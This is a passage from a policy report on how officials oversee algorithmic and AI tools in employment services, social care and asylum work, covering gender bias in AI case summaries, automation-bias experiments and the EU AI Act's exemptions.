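| Deference | Disagree with the program more often | Changes stay rare | Clerks miss them |
| Pressure | Disagree with the program more often | Changes become common | Clerks notice but leave them |

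If shortage of time were a reason, offices with fewer clients per clerk would make more changes. Several explanations may hold at once. Agreement between clerks does not prove that they are right, because two clerks may share the same low opinion of people from a certain housing estate. To measure accuracy, the job centre would have to give some people in the third profile the help that the rules denied them and see whether more of them found work than similar people who did not get it.

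It would also have to look at whose profiles clerks changed to check for selective adherence, which researchers have tested for in experiments with Dutch civil servants.

Outsiders could do little of this for Poland. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska later studied the profiling algorithm's reliability in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* They point out that because access to such algorithms is restricted, it is often unknown whether the statistical models behind them used reliable data.

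### The Austrian job-centre model

Austria's public employment service built a similar tool, known as AMAS or the "AMS algorithm", to estimate job seekers' prospects. The data protection authority banned it in August 2020. According to a judgment by Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), the authority conceded that advisers had the final say, but only under internal guidelines that did not bind the service and that nobody could enforce. The authority also argued that advisers might rely on the score alone in some cases.

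After five years of litigation, Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled for the employment service on 1 September 2025. It held that the tool complied with data protection law because advisers kept full power to decide and could override it using other information, as summarised in Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025). Polish clerks could also change a profile but almost never did. To judge whether advisers really decide, a court would need evidence of what they do with the score as well as the rules that allow them to reject it.

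VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the employment service had to delete all the tool's data after the ban and that the project is over. Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, nevertheless writes that the court's decision supports the tool's "continued use".

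## AI-written case notes and summaries in English social care

English councils decide who gets social care largely from written descriptions, and AI now drafts some of them. When an older person asks for help with washing or meals, a social worker talks to them and writes an assessment of what they can and cannot do. Managers and other social workers may later use that assessment to decide how much care the person gets and how soon.

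Transcription tools record a meeting and turn it into a draft note, assessment or list of actions. *Transcribing trust* (Parker, 2025) mentions two, Magic Notes, made by the company Beam, and Minute, which the government built for councils. By early 2026, 85 local authorities were using such tools in social care, according to research cited in CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Other programs summarise existing case files, which can cover decades. People have come to harm because a worker did not know about something in their file.

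### Where the saved time goes

In a pilot in Swindon, the time needed to write up an assessment fell from 4 hours to 1.5, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026). The assessment conversation also fell from 90 minutes to 30, which is less clearly a benefit. Some of that hour may be time that social workers used to spend taking notes. In CELCIS's webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, Stephen Morgan, who runs social work in Dumfries and Galloway, Scotland, said that some staff reported manual notes taking up 30 to 40 per cent of some complex meetings. At that rate, removing note-taking would cut a 90-minute conversation to about an hour. The department does not explain the other half-hour reduction, and people who are slow to admit difficulties may need that time.

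Morgan's staff reported saving up to nine hours a week in their own pilot. He says the aim was not to cut costs and that his social workers are already too busy. He adds that some other areas have used the freed time to give social workers more cases. Eichler (2026) reports in *Worcestershire council eyes AI as 22 social care roles face axe* that an AI tool could help replace the posts the council is cutting. A council that uses the saved hours to raise caseloads or cut posts leaves its staff less time to check what the tool has written.

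### Invented and distorted notes

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of AI, published a field study of these tools in February 2026. CASCAIDr (2026), an organisation that advises on care law, reports that the study covered 17 councils in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025. Oliver Bruff, a researcher at the institute, told the CELCIS webinar that the team held 39 interviews, mostly with social workers who used the tools.

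Most said the tools saved time. Some halved the hours they spent on documents, and a few could work normal hours for the first time in years. They also felt more present in meetings because they no longer had to type. But even enthusiasts had seen the tools add false information. One draft recorded that a person had shown signs of suicidal thoughts, though nobody had mentioned any in the conversation. CARE describes false warnings like this appearing in official records, but in the case Bruff described, the social worker deleted the passage before the note reached the council's system.

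Other drafts contained the wrong names, or described the weather and the family's pets when the important matter was the parents' intense arguments at home, which distressed the child. One social worker called the way her tool referred to children "horrific" and spent a lot of time rewriting its wording.

Social workers varied widely in how they checked AI drafts. Some compared the draft line by line with what they remembered and saved no time. Others read it for two minutes, looked for glaring mistakes and pasted it into the file. None of those interviewed thought errors were getting into their own records, but several had seen what looked like AI errors in colleagues' records. The people who agreed to an interview may be unusually careful, or they may overrate their own checking. Interviews can't show which is true or how common the errors are, and most councils have measured only the time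 saved.

A social worker is better placed to check a draft than an asylum caseworker who receives a summary of somebody else's interview, because she was in the room. Later readers of her note don't have that advantage. Ellen Lefley of the legal charity JUSTICE points out that some tools delete the recording within 30 days as standard (Hilborne, 2026, *Family justice “at risk from AI transcription tools”*). If a council then relies on the note in care proceedings and a parent denies having said something, the court has no recording to check. A parent could also falsely deny an accurate note. Lefley adds that some tools fill in gaps when the sound is poor, which makes the text more fluent but invented content more likely.

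When social workers took notes by hand, courts managed without recordings, and a social worker could explain why she had written a particular sentence. If AI wrote the sentence, she may only be able to say that she did not notice it. Keeping the audio would help, but it would mean storing many hours of intimate conversation. JUSTICE wants judges, social workers and families to help set the rules.

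### Who answers for the record

Social workers told the institute's researchers that they accept responsibility for what the tools write, in line with their professional duties. Bruff questions whether they should bear all of that responsibility when the fault may lie in a model built by a distant company. The social workers also had little guidance. Some councils banned the tools from statutory work (tasks required by law), while others encouraged their use. Some police forces would not allow the tools in joint meetings with children.

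The Department for Education published its guidance for England, *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care*, on 20 November 2026. The guidance is non-statutory, so it creates no new legal duty to test a tool or keep a recording. At its launch Isabelle Trowler, the chief social worker for children, said organisations "must take responsibility" for governing the tools and supporting their use. If councils act on this, it would move some of the burden away from individuals.

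Public support also depends on whether a social worker checks the AI's summary. In *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, Meers, Leishman, Salter and their co-authors (2026) showed carers in England one of three versions of a needs assessment. The social worker took notes by hand, used an AI tool and checked the summary, or used the tool with no mention of a check. Carers rated the version with no mention of a check much worse on almost everything. They rated the checked version above handwritten notes for transparency and for giving enough information for a fair decision, but lower for privacy and for treating the person as more than a case. The carers were judging an imagined assessment, and the statement that a social worker checked the summary could describe a line-by-line reading or a two-minute one.

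### The same record with the gender changed

A person who was at the meeting can spot an invented symptom, but would find it much harder to notice that a tool describes women's needs more mildly than men's. Rickman, at the London School of Economics, tested for this difference using real records from a London council (*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, 2025).

Rickman began with the files of 3,046 older people, written between 2010 and 2020, and took the passages in which social workers describe a person's needs. He kept those of 200 to 500 words and removed any that would not make sense with the gender changed, such as those mentioning a mastectomy. He used a language model, Meta's Llama 3, to tidy the spelling and then write a second version of each passage with only the gender changed, so that Mrs Smith became Mr Smith. Software checked that the two versions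 matched sentence by sentence, apart from gendered words. This left 617 pairs, 361 originally about women and 256 about men.

Four models then summarised both versions. Two dated from 2024, Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, and two from 2019, Meta's BART and Google's T5. Each worked under six different length limits, so

*617 records × 2 genders × 4 models × 6 length limits = 29,616 summaries*

or 14,808 pairs. The standard behind the test is counterfactual fairness, which requires that changing only a person's gender should not change how likely the model is to produce any given output. Those probabilities are hard to compare for whole passages of text, so Rickman compared the summaries in other ways. Two programs scored each sentence as positive or negative. He dropped a third because it gave different scores to the original records when only the gender differed. He also counted terms on themes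 such as physical health, and compared the use of individual words, with a correction for the fact that testing thousands of words will turn up some differences by luck.

Llama 3 treated men and women alike on all these measures, but Gemma did not.

| Model and term | Uses in women's summaries | Uses in men's summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma: physical health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Gemma: mental health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 |
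| Gemma: "unable" | 276 | 373 |
| Gemma: "complex" | 105 | 167 |
| Gemma: "disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| Gemma: "despite" | 753 | 478 |
| Llama 3: physical health terms | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Llama 3: mental health terms | 2,930 | 2,912 |

In one pair of summaries, Gemma described an 84-year-old man who lived alone and had a complex medical history, poor mobility and no care package. Given the same record with the gender changed, it described an 84-year-old woman who lived alone and, despite her limitations, was independent and able to manage her personal care. A manager with only one visit to allocate would probably give it to the man.

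Gemma's summaries of men were also more negative in tone, which may help men here because a gloomier description suggests greater need. The gap was small, about four points out of 100 on one measure and less than one on the other. The two measures hardly agreed on individual summaries, so the word counts are better evidence.

Gemma mostly left things out of women's summaries rather than inventing things about men. Rickman searched every summary for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases, across all four models, in which a model had added a condition missing from the record. A later paper, *Sex and gender in digital mental health*, says instead that Gemma recast women's physical problems as anxiety and emotional sensitivity. Rickman's figures do not support this, since Gemma used more mental health terms for men than for women.

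### Whether newer models do the same

Both newer models in the test date from 2024 and were small even then, with 7 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Rickman did not test the products that councils buy. Llama 3 had also prepared the texts it later summarised, which might have improved its results. When he repeated the test on about 400 invented case notes, he found the same pattern as before for each model.

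Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the test on care records with current models. The most closely related later work suggests that improving models' general ability does not remove the problem. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) found differences by race and gender in summaries of people's life stories, such as more emphasis on work for Black women and on leisure for white women. Larger models did not necessarily do better, and some may have done worse. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) found that models had stable biases when they reasoned about patients, but that these biases differed between models.

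A model's age does not explain the variation in Rickman's results, since Gemma showed more differences than the two models from 2019. A council also can't solve the problem just by choosing Llama 3. Rickman cites another study in which that model showed more gender bias when it summarised material based on Wikipedia. The result depends on the combination of model and task, so a council has to test the one it uses.

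### Why a careful reader would miss it

A social worker who compares Gemma's summary of the 84-year-old woman with the full record may restore the poor mobility. But every summary leaves something out, and the social worker has no summary of a man with the same record to show that the omission follows a pattern. Many of the milder phrases, such as "requires assistance", are also true, so they don't look like errors.

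Reading more summaries doesn't make the gender difference much easier to detect. Gemma wrote 3,702 summaries about women and the same number about men. If "complex" appeared at most once in each, it was in 2.8 per cent of the women's summaries and 4.5 per cent of the men's. Someone who read 50 summaries about women would expect to see the word once or twice, compared with about twice if the same people had been men. By the formula used earlier for the asylum pilots, detecting this difference reliably would take about 2,000 summaries about each gender.

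Gender bias in AI-written summaries can be tested by having a model summarise the same case notes twice, with only the person's gender changed. A difference between summaries of women's and men's ordinary council files, even 2,000 of each, would not prove bias, because the women and men who receive care differ in age, illness and whether they live with a partner. The test needs many swapped pairs, since these models can produce a different summary each time they run, and one pair may differ by chance.

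A human reviewer therefore offers little protection against this kind of bias, however conscientious they are. The council or the supplier has to look for it across many records, and look again whenever the model changes. Rickman has published his code, so a council with its own records and some technical staff could run the test. It could also adapt the method to ethnicity, though changing only a person's ethnicity in a record is harder than changing "Mrs" to "Mr".

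### From milder wording to less care

Rickman argues that if a summary plays down a woman's needs, staff may give her less care than a man with the same needs, or give it later. The argument is reasonable because councils allocate care according to need. But Rickman inferred this effect from the wording of summaries, and no study has yet measured whether biased summaries lead to unequal care.

Some differences in wording matter more than others under the law. Under the Care Act 2014 regulations, an adult qualifies for support if an impairment or illness leaves them unable to achieve at least two listed outcomes, such as eating properly or keeping clean, and this significantly affects their wellbeing. Someone who can manage only with help counts as unable. A social worker who knows the rules should therefore treat a man who is "unable" to wash and a woman who "requires assistance" with washing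 in the same way. But if the woman is described as "independent", a reader who believes it could decide that she doesn't qualify.

Staff may correct a misleading summary when they meet the person, though Rickman thinks it optimistic to expect this to remove the whole effect. If staff use the summary to decide which cases are urgent, they may meet the person late or not at all. Social workers may also play down women's needs in their own summaries. Rickman did not test human summaries, so his results cannot show whether using Gemma would make a council's decisions more or less equal than they are now.

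An experiment could fill much of the gap. Researchers could give several hundred social workers the same set of cases, randomly show each of them either the milder or the stronger summary, and ask how many hours of care they would recommend and how soon. Each person's gender should be the same in both versions, so that any difference in the recommendations comes from the wording and not from the social workers' views about men and women. Half of the social workers could also receive the full record, so that researchers can see how often they open it and whether it changes their answer.

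## Experiments on officials who receive algorithmic advice

Researchers have not tested how AI summaries affect social care decisions, but they have run many experiments in which people receive a score or a prediction before making a decision. Some of these experiments involved caseworkers handling real cases. Participants ignored advice that would have helped them in some experiments and followed wrong advice in others.

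### Predictions about Dutch teachers

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, looked for automation bias and selective adherence in three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 people received a prediction of teachers' performance along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Those who were told it came from an algorithm did not follow it more often, so the experiment provided no evidence that people defer to machines in particular.

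This comparison cannot show whether people rely too much on advice in general. If 60 per cent of each group had followed a prediction they should have doubted, the experiment would still have found no automation bias. The result is reassuring for an office that replaces a colleague's assessment with a program's, but less informative for one that gives officials a score where they previously had no advice.

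The second experiment, with 904 people, confirmed this result and also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. Such selective adherence can lead to discrimination even when the algorithm treats both groups equally. For example, if an algorithm wrongly gives poor ratings to 100 minority teachers and 100 others, and officials accept 60 of the ratings in the first group and 40 in the second, the errors harm 20 more minority teachers than others. The overall acceptance rate of 50 per cent does not show this difference.

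In the third experiment, 1,345 civil servants showed no automation bias either, and this time no selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the childcare benefits scandal, which had broken shortly before, had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but civil servants may always have differed from the public, or they may have guessed what the experiment was about and answered accordingly. Only a similar test before the scandal could have settled the question.

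### Hiring and lending in Italy and Germany

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran with professionals from companies rather than government. The researchers first recruited 528 people to play job and loan applicants, who added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to pay back. They then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality, which lowered their measured accuracy by about seven percentage points. The generic models strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans.

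Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Among the professionals, 460 worked without AI, 474 had the fair model and 477 had the generic one. The researchers told participants which model they had and warned those with the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how each characteristic affected the grade, so a participant could see that an applicant had gained marks for being a man. Participants earned more if an applicant they had chosen performed well.

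Participants made little use of the advice. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the model. They also followed the discriminatory model as readily as the fair one, despite the warning.

The AI's advice had only a weak influence on participants, but it still changed who was chosen. Participants without AI tended to favour women. The fair model removed that preference, while the generic model led participants to discriminate against women and Italians, even though they followed its advice too little to benefit from its accuracy.

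Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people followed the generic model more often when it matched their own preferences. Their measurements don't clearly support this. Participants' stated preferences affected their choices, but about as much with either model as without one. If people had followed the generic model mainly when it matched their preferences, those who preferred men would have shifted further towards choosing men than other participants did, and preferences would have affected choices more with the model than without it.

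EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the same research centre, says that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The experiment supports the first point. On the second, participants probably reduced discrimination compared with letting the generic model decide alone, because they often ignored that model, which strongly favoured men.

### Risk scores for American judges

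Some American courts give judges a score that estimates whether a defendant will commit another offence or fail to appear if released before trial. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) summarises earlier experiments in which Ben Green and Yiling Chen tested such scores on members of the public. The scores could make participants' predictions more accurate, but participants were poor at telling when a score was reliable, tended to depart from it in the wrong cases, and showed racial bias in how they used it.

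A judge deciding on bail has to predict the risk of release and weigh it against the harm of jailing somebody who has not been convicted. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) describes an experiment with 2,140 members of the public, in which seeing a risk score changed how participants weighed such considerations. In simulated bail decisions, they became more sensitive to risk, which increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9 per cent. In simulated decisions on government loans, they became more cautious and gave 8.3 per cent less aid. These shifts counteracted the benefit of better predictions. An accurate fraud score might similarly lead visa officials to think more about fraud and less about the applicant's reasons for travelling.

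Evidence from real courts is more mixed. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes the first field experiment, in which a judge received risk scores and a recommendation in randomly selected cases. The early data showed little overall effect on the judge's decisions, though a single judge may be unusual. Research that Green cites found that judges in several other places often detained people despite recommendations to release them. Some were also harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Police in London, by contrast, trusted live facial recognition too much and judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

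### Caseworkers with real cases

The best evidence that advice can help comes from American child protection, where workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In *Better Together*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomised whether workers had access to an algorithm for this decision. Access reduced child injuries by 29 per cent and also reduced the agency's surveillance of Black children. Workers with access looked more closely at other information that the algorithm had drawn their attention to.

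A second randomised evaluation, *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, covered 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a risk score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, but changed little for lower-risk children. Later reports of maltreatment fell. Some of that fall could be due to the placements, since neighbours and teachers have less reason to report parents whose child no longer lives at home. The evaluation found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities.

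A tool can improve decisions in an experiment even if officials catch none of its mistakes. If officials working alone would get 200 of 1,000 decisions wrong and the tool would get 120 wrong, officials who always copy the tool would also get 120 wrong. Errors would fall by 40 per cent, although the officials had contributed nothing. To test what officials contribute, researchers need cases in which the tool is known to be wrong.

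In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers use a score when deciding which child welfare reports to investigate, and a software fault gave some families the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even if overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They hadn't been told about the errors, but could see other information about the family. A later version of the analysis found slight automation bias in cases where workers needed approval to close a report without an investigation. Extra work for disagreeing can therefore have some effect even on staff who are good at spotting errors. This matters for tools like IPIC, where caseworkers are asked for reasons only when they reject a recommendation.

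In *How Do Human Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine Generated Risk Scores*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) used transcripts of caseworkers' discussions to study their reasoning. Caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range and paid attention to very high or very low ones. When they disagreed with a score, they partly attributed this to the algorithm putting too much weight on the family's history. They may have been right, or they may have been justifying a decision they had already made. Because caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores, a tool's average accuracy is a poor guide to its influence in such an office. An error that moves a family from the middle of the range to the top is likely to matter much more than one that moves it within the middle.

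Officials can also believe a prediction and respond to it in an unexpected way. In *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, Arni and Körtner (2026) gave caseworkers in public employment agencies predictions of how long job seekers would remain unemployed, so that they would spend more effort on people at risk of long-term unemployment. The caseworkers updated their beliefs and changed their behaviour, but not in the intended way. Counting how many accepted the predictions would not have revealed this behaviour.

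Experiments with AI-written text are rarer. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a randomised trial in Los Angeles of a chatbot that helps caseworkers with the rules on food stamps and public health insurance, a task similar to that of the Home Office's Asylum Policy Search. The chatbot improved caseworkers' accuracy by an average of 40 per cent, and most in the hardest cases. If that is a relative gain, a caseworker who used to get 50 of 100 answers right would get 70. In a 14-week pilot, however, staff tended to use the chatbot less over time. The average also doesn't show what happens when the chatbot is wrong. No published experiment appears to have tested asylum officials with AI summaries, or counted how often they notice omissions.

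### Why the results differ

The findings differ partly because some errors were easier to see than others. An Allegheny worker who knew that a family had been reported several times could see that a low score looked odd. A caseworker who reads a fluent summary of an asylum interview has nothing to suggest that a sentence about an arrest is missing. The Allegheny result is encouraging for scores that officials see beside a full record, but it does not apply to tools that replace the record.

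The timing of advice also matters, because an official who has already formed a view can compare the advice with it, while one who sees the advice first may interpret the other evidence in light of it. The effect could be larger if the advice arrives before the evidence exists, as in Germany, where interviewers see the result of a dialect test before they question the applicant. None of these experiments measured how advice changes the questions an official asks.

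*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* reviews research suggesting that complex tasks and time pressure make people rely too heavily on decision support, while having to answer to others for a decision reduces automation bias. The effect of accountability depends, though, on what those others want. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals said they saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. A caseworker whose manager holds them accountable for the number of cases closed may well check the advice less than one who answers to nobody.

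Real consequences can make officials more careful, but more about some mistakes than others. If a judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, the mistake may be on the news, whereas nobody will know if the judge detains someone who would have caused no trouble. This may be why judges override recommendations to release more readily than one would expect from the evidence. A caseworker who fears blame for wrongly granting asylum could have a similar reason to accept a dialect result that casts doubt on an applicant's claim and question one that supports it. Participants in an online experiment, who risk only a small payment, have little reason to feel that pressure.

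### From a questionnaire to an office with targets

The Dutch experiments were vignette studies, in which people read a short invented case and say what they would do. Researchers can change one detail at a time and know exactly what each participant saw. The usual drawback is that a participant has all the evidence on a screen or two and no queue of other cases. In an office, an official also has to decide whether to open the file. One can separate the two steps:

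*share of errors caught = share of cases in which the official examines the evidence × share of errors noticed on examination*

A vignette study mostly measures how often people notice errors in evidence they examine, because it shows the evidence to every participant. Suppose participants notice 80 per cent of errors. If officials with a daily target examine the original evidence in only half of their cases, they will catch 40 per cent of errors, even if they are as perceptive as the participants. Halving the target might help them catch more errors than any amount of training would.

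Vignettes can also make officials' judgement look worse than it is. A real caseworker may remember a similar case, ask a colleague or telephone the applicant's lawyer. Experienced staff may also know which of a tool's outputs to distrust, while participants who first see the tool in an experiment cannot. The studies are therefore better evidence that a bias exists, and of what strengthens it, than of how many wrong decisions it causes in a particular office. Researchers need trials in the office itself to measure those.

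### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green thinks governments place the burden of proof on the wrong side. He reviewed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on human oversight of public algorithms. Some restrict decisions made without human involvement, which does little to address the many tools that already leave the decision to an official. Others rely on officials' discretion, although people often override algorithms in the wrong cases. The most demanding documents call for "meaningful" oversight, in which officials can override the tool, understand it and consider all the relevant information. None of them defines the term, and Green argues that people either already have these powers but don't use them well, or find the task too hard.

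His second argument is that a weak safeguard can be worse than none because it makes a bad tool look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use a risk score as long as it did not determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score that never changes a sentence is useless, and if it does change one, the court's worries about its accuracy still apply. British ministers reason similarly when they answer questions about faulty asylum summaries by saying that a caseworker makes the decision.

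Human oversight also shifts blame onto the officials who use a system. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers who had used it. The officers could have investigated better, but they had not chosen to buy the system, which the chief himself had admitted was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

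Green proposes that an agency should have to justify a tool in writing before using it for important decisions. The agency would first ask whether the tool belongs in the decision, given how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the tool is. If officials are to oversee the tool, the agency would need evidence that they can, from experiments first with members of the public and then with practitioners in a laboratory. It would also need a plan for monitoring the tool in use, for instance by checking overrides for racial disparities. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the tool. One model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's permission to use surveillance technology.

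The child protection trials are the most obvious reply to Green. They are newer than his article and show that officials with a score can protect children better than officials without one. They do not show that officials catch the tool's errors, so they leave much of his first argument unanswered. But they weaken any presumption that advice makes decisions worse, and they point to a drawback of his proposal. If access to a tool really cuts child injuries by 29 per cent, children will suffer avoidable injuries during each year spent proving that staff can oversee it. Officials working without a tool never had to pass such a test. Green answers that an agency that rejects an algorithm can still pursue other reforms. That is true in principle, but those reforms may not happen.

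A strict rule requiring proof before use would have delayed or prevented the trials on real cases that produced the most convincing evidence in favour of these tools. An agency could reasonably treat a small randomised trial as part of the proof, and require laboratory evidence and public approval before starting it.

The harm from wrongly refusing asylum is harder to measure than injuries to children, which researchers can count, because nobody normally learns what happened to the person refused. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, raise a similar problem for courts, which may struggle to prove automation bias when the correct decision is unknown. Researchers can avoid this problem by putting errors into a document and testing whether officials notice them, since the researchers know what is wrong with the document even if nobody knows whether the applicant is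 a refugee.

Experiments cannot settle the last part of Green's argument, that some tools would be unjust even if they worked perfectly. Officials who correct every error in a facial recognition system would still be running mass surveillance, and their corrections would make the system harder to oppose. Whether the same objection applies to a welfare score or an asylum summary is a political judgement, which is one reason Green wants public approval as well as evidence.

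### Remedies and what they cost

Researchers have tested some of the usual remedies for over-reliance, while others rest mainly on common sense.

| Remedy | Evidence | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the advice | Improved decisions in some experiments | The official has to do the work first |
| Having to answer to others for the decision | Reduced automation bias in experiments | Can backfire if managers reward speed |
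| Training | Reduced automation bias but did not remove it | Staff time, with no effect on targets |
| Explaining the advice | Did not help, and sometimes increased trust in wrong advice | Can make a bad recommendation look well founded |
| Links to the source | Recommended; no published test on officials | Works only if officials open them |
| Giving reasons for agreeing | Recommended; no published test on officials | Invites standard phrases |
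| Planted errors | Recommended; can measure how many errors officials catch | Time to prepare and review test cases |

Green describes judging first, where officials record their own view before seeing the algorithm's advice, as promising and cites experiments in which it helped people to work with an algorithm. This is easy to arrange for a score or an age estimate, because the software can hide the result until the official has recorded a view. For a summary, it could remove the benefit, because caseworkers who had to read the transcript first would save no reading time. Requiring it in a random tenth of cases would reduce the average saving in the British pilot from 23 minutes to about 21. Only the applicants in those cases would be directly protected, but managers would learn how often the summary changes what caseworkers think.

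Explanations are the remedy policymakers favour most, despite the evidence against them. An official can know why a program reached its answer without knowing whether the answer is right. In several experiments that Green reviews, explanations did not help people use predictions better, and in some they made people trust a wrong recommendation more. Showing people how a model worked also made them less able to detect its mistakes. Likewise, the Joint Research Centre's participants could see the marks for gender but still followed the discriminatory model as readily as the fair one.

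Training has a better record, but automation bias persisted even when people were trained and explicitly told to verify the system's output. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to help users stay aware of the bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier point out that its causes also include motivation and the way an organisation works, which providers do not control. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's interviews asked for guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. A visa office could supply the guidance immediately. Feedback on refusals is much harder to provide, because no one can observe whether a refused applicant would have gone home on time.

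Links to the source would make checking quicker, but officials would still need a reason to check. Grimon and Mills found that workers scrutinised information the algorithm had emphasised, which suggests that a tool can direct attention to the record as well as away from it. This is somewhat encouraging, but if a summary links to five passages, an official may read those five closely and never see a sixth that the program left out.

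Some American agencies require officials to give written reasons and get a supervisor's approval when they override algorithmic advice. Green lists this requirement among the practices that still need evaluation. It may stop careless or biased departures from good advice, but, as with IPIC, it also makes bad advice easier to follow than to reject. If officials also had to justify agreeing with the advice, they could paste the same sentence into every file, so someone would have to read at least a sample of their reasons.

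An office could at least measure how well its own safeguard works by planting errors, for example by removing facts from the summaries of closed cases. If caseworkers caught 70 of 100 planted errors, the true detection rate would probably lie between about 60 and 79 per cent, which is precise enough to show whether the office relies on a check that often fails. At an hour a case, the test would take caseworkers 100 hours, plus preparation. The office should not use the results to rank individuals, because someone who catches seven errors out of ten might have a true rate anywhere from about 35 to 93 per cent, and caseworkers who expect to be marked will read the test cases more carefully than the real ones.

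## The EU AI Act's exemption for preparatory tools

No law yet requires offices to plant errors or otherwise test whether their officials catch a tool's mistakes. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, will require some other safeguards, but only for high-risk systems. It classes most software that helps officials decide asylum claims as high-risk, though it exempts tools that do only preparatory work. These probably include many tools that produce interview summaries and translations.

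### High-risk uses in migration

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, such as employment, policing and public benefits. Point 7 covers four uses in migration, asylum and border control:

- polygraphs and similar tools, such as software that looks for signs of lying in a traveller's voice
- assessing the risk that a person poses, including the risk of irregular migration
- helping authorities to examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits, including by assessing how reliable the evidence is
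- detecting, recognising or identifying people, except by verifying travel documents

The main guide to these categories is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. The Commission interprets "helping" broadly, so a tool that analyses an interview long before the decision can fall under point 7 if its output is relevant to the merits of the claim.

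Authorities may still use high-risk systems. The company or public body that develops the system, called the provider, must use data of adequate quality, write technical documentation and make sure the system is accurate enough for its purpose. A public body must assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, and must tell people when the system helps decide their case.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, disregard their output and stay aware of automation bias. The article mentions this bias particularly in connection with systems that inform human decisions. The awareness requirement is the Act's most direct response to officials who trust a tool too much, though awareness alone does not remove the bias.

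### Four grounds for exemption

Under Article 6(3), a system on the Annex III list is not classified as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), a legal blog post, sets out the four conditions, of which a system has to meet only one. The examples in the table come from the Commission's draft.

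| Condition | Exempt | Not exempt |
|---|---|---|
| The system performs a narrow procedural task | Filing scanned visa documents in fixed folders | Marking documents as "useful" or "less useful" |
| It improves the result of a completed human activity | Correcting the grammar of a finished decision | Adding reasons that the official did not give |
| It detects patterns in past decisions and does not replace or influence them without proper human review | Checking completed files for inconsistent decisions | Proposing outcomes in live cases |
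| It prepares for an assessment | Finding the relevant law for an official | Recommending what to do in a particular case |

The European Commission wants providers to interpret these conditions narrowly, bearing in mind that an exempt tool should not materially influence decisions. But it adds that the exemption involves no separate assessment of the risk. A provider whose tool meets one of the conditions therefore doesn't have to test whether officials decide differently when they use it.

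A system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the exemption's conditions. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or likely behaviour. Using visa applicants' age and nationality to predict who will overstay is profiling, while simply grouping them by age is not necessarily profiling.

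The provider decides whether its own system qualifies. Before releasing the system, the provider must write down its intended purpose, why it falls under Annex III, which condition for exemption it meets and why it does not profile anyone. None of this requires the provider to measure the system's errors or its effects on decisions. The provider must also register the system in an EU database. National authorities can ask for the written assessment, order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules, and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid those rules.

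A public body that develops its own tool is also the tool's provider. If the UK were in the EU, the Home Office would therefore decide for itself whether its summarisation tool was high-risk.

### Where the Commission draws the line

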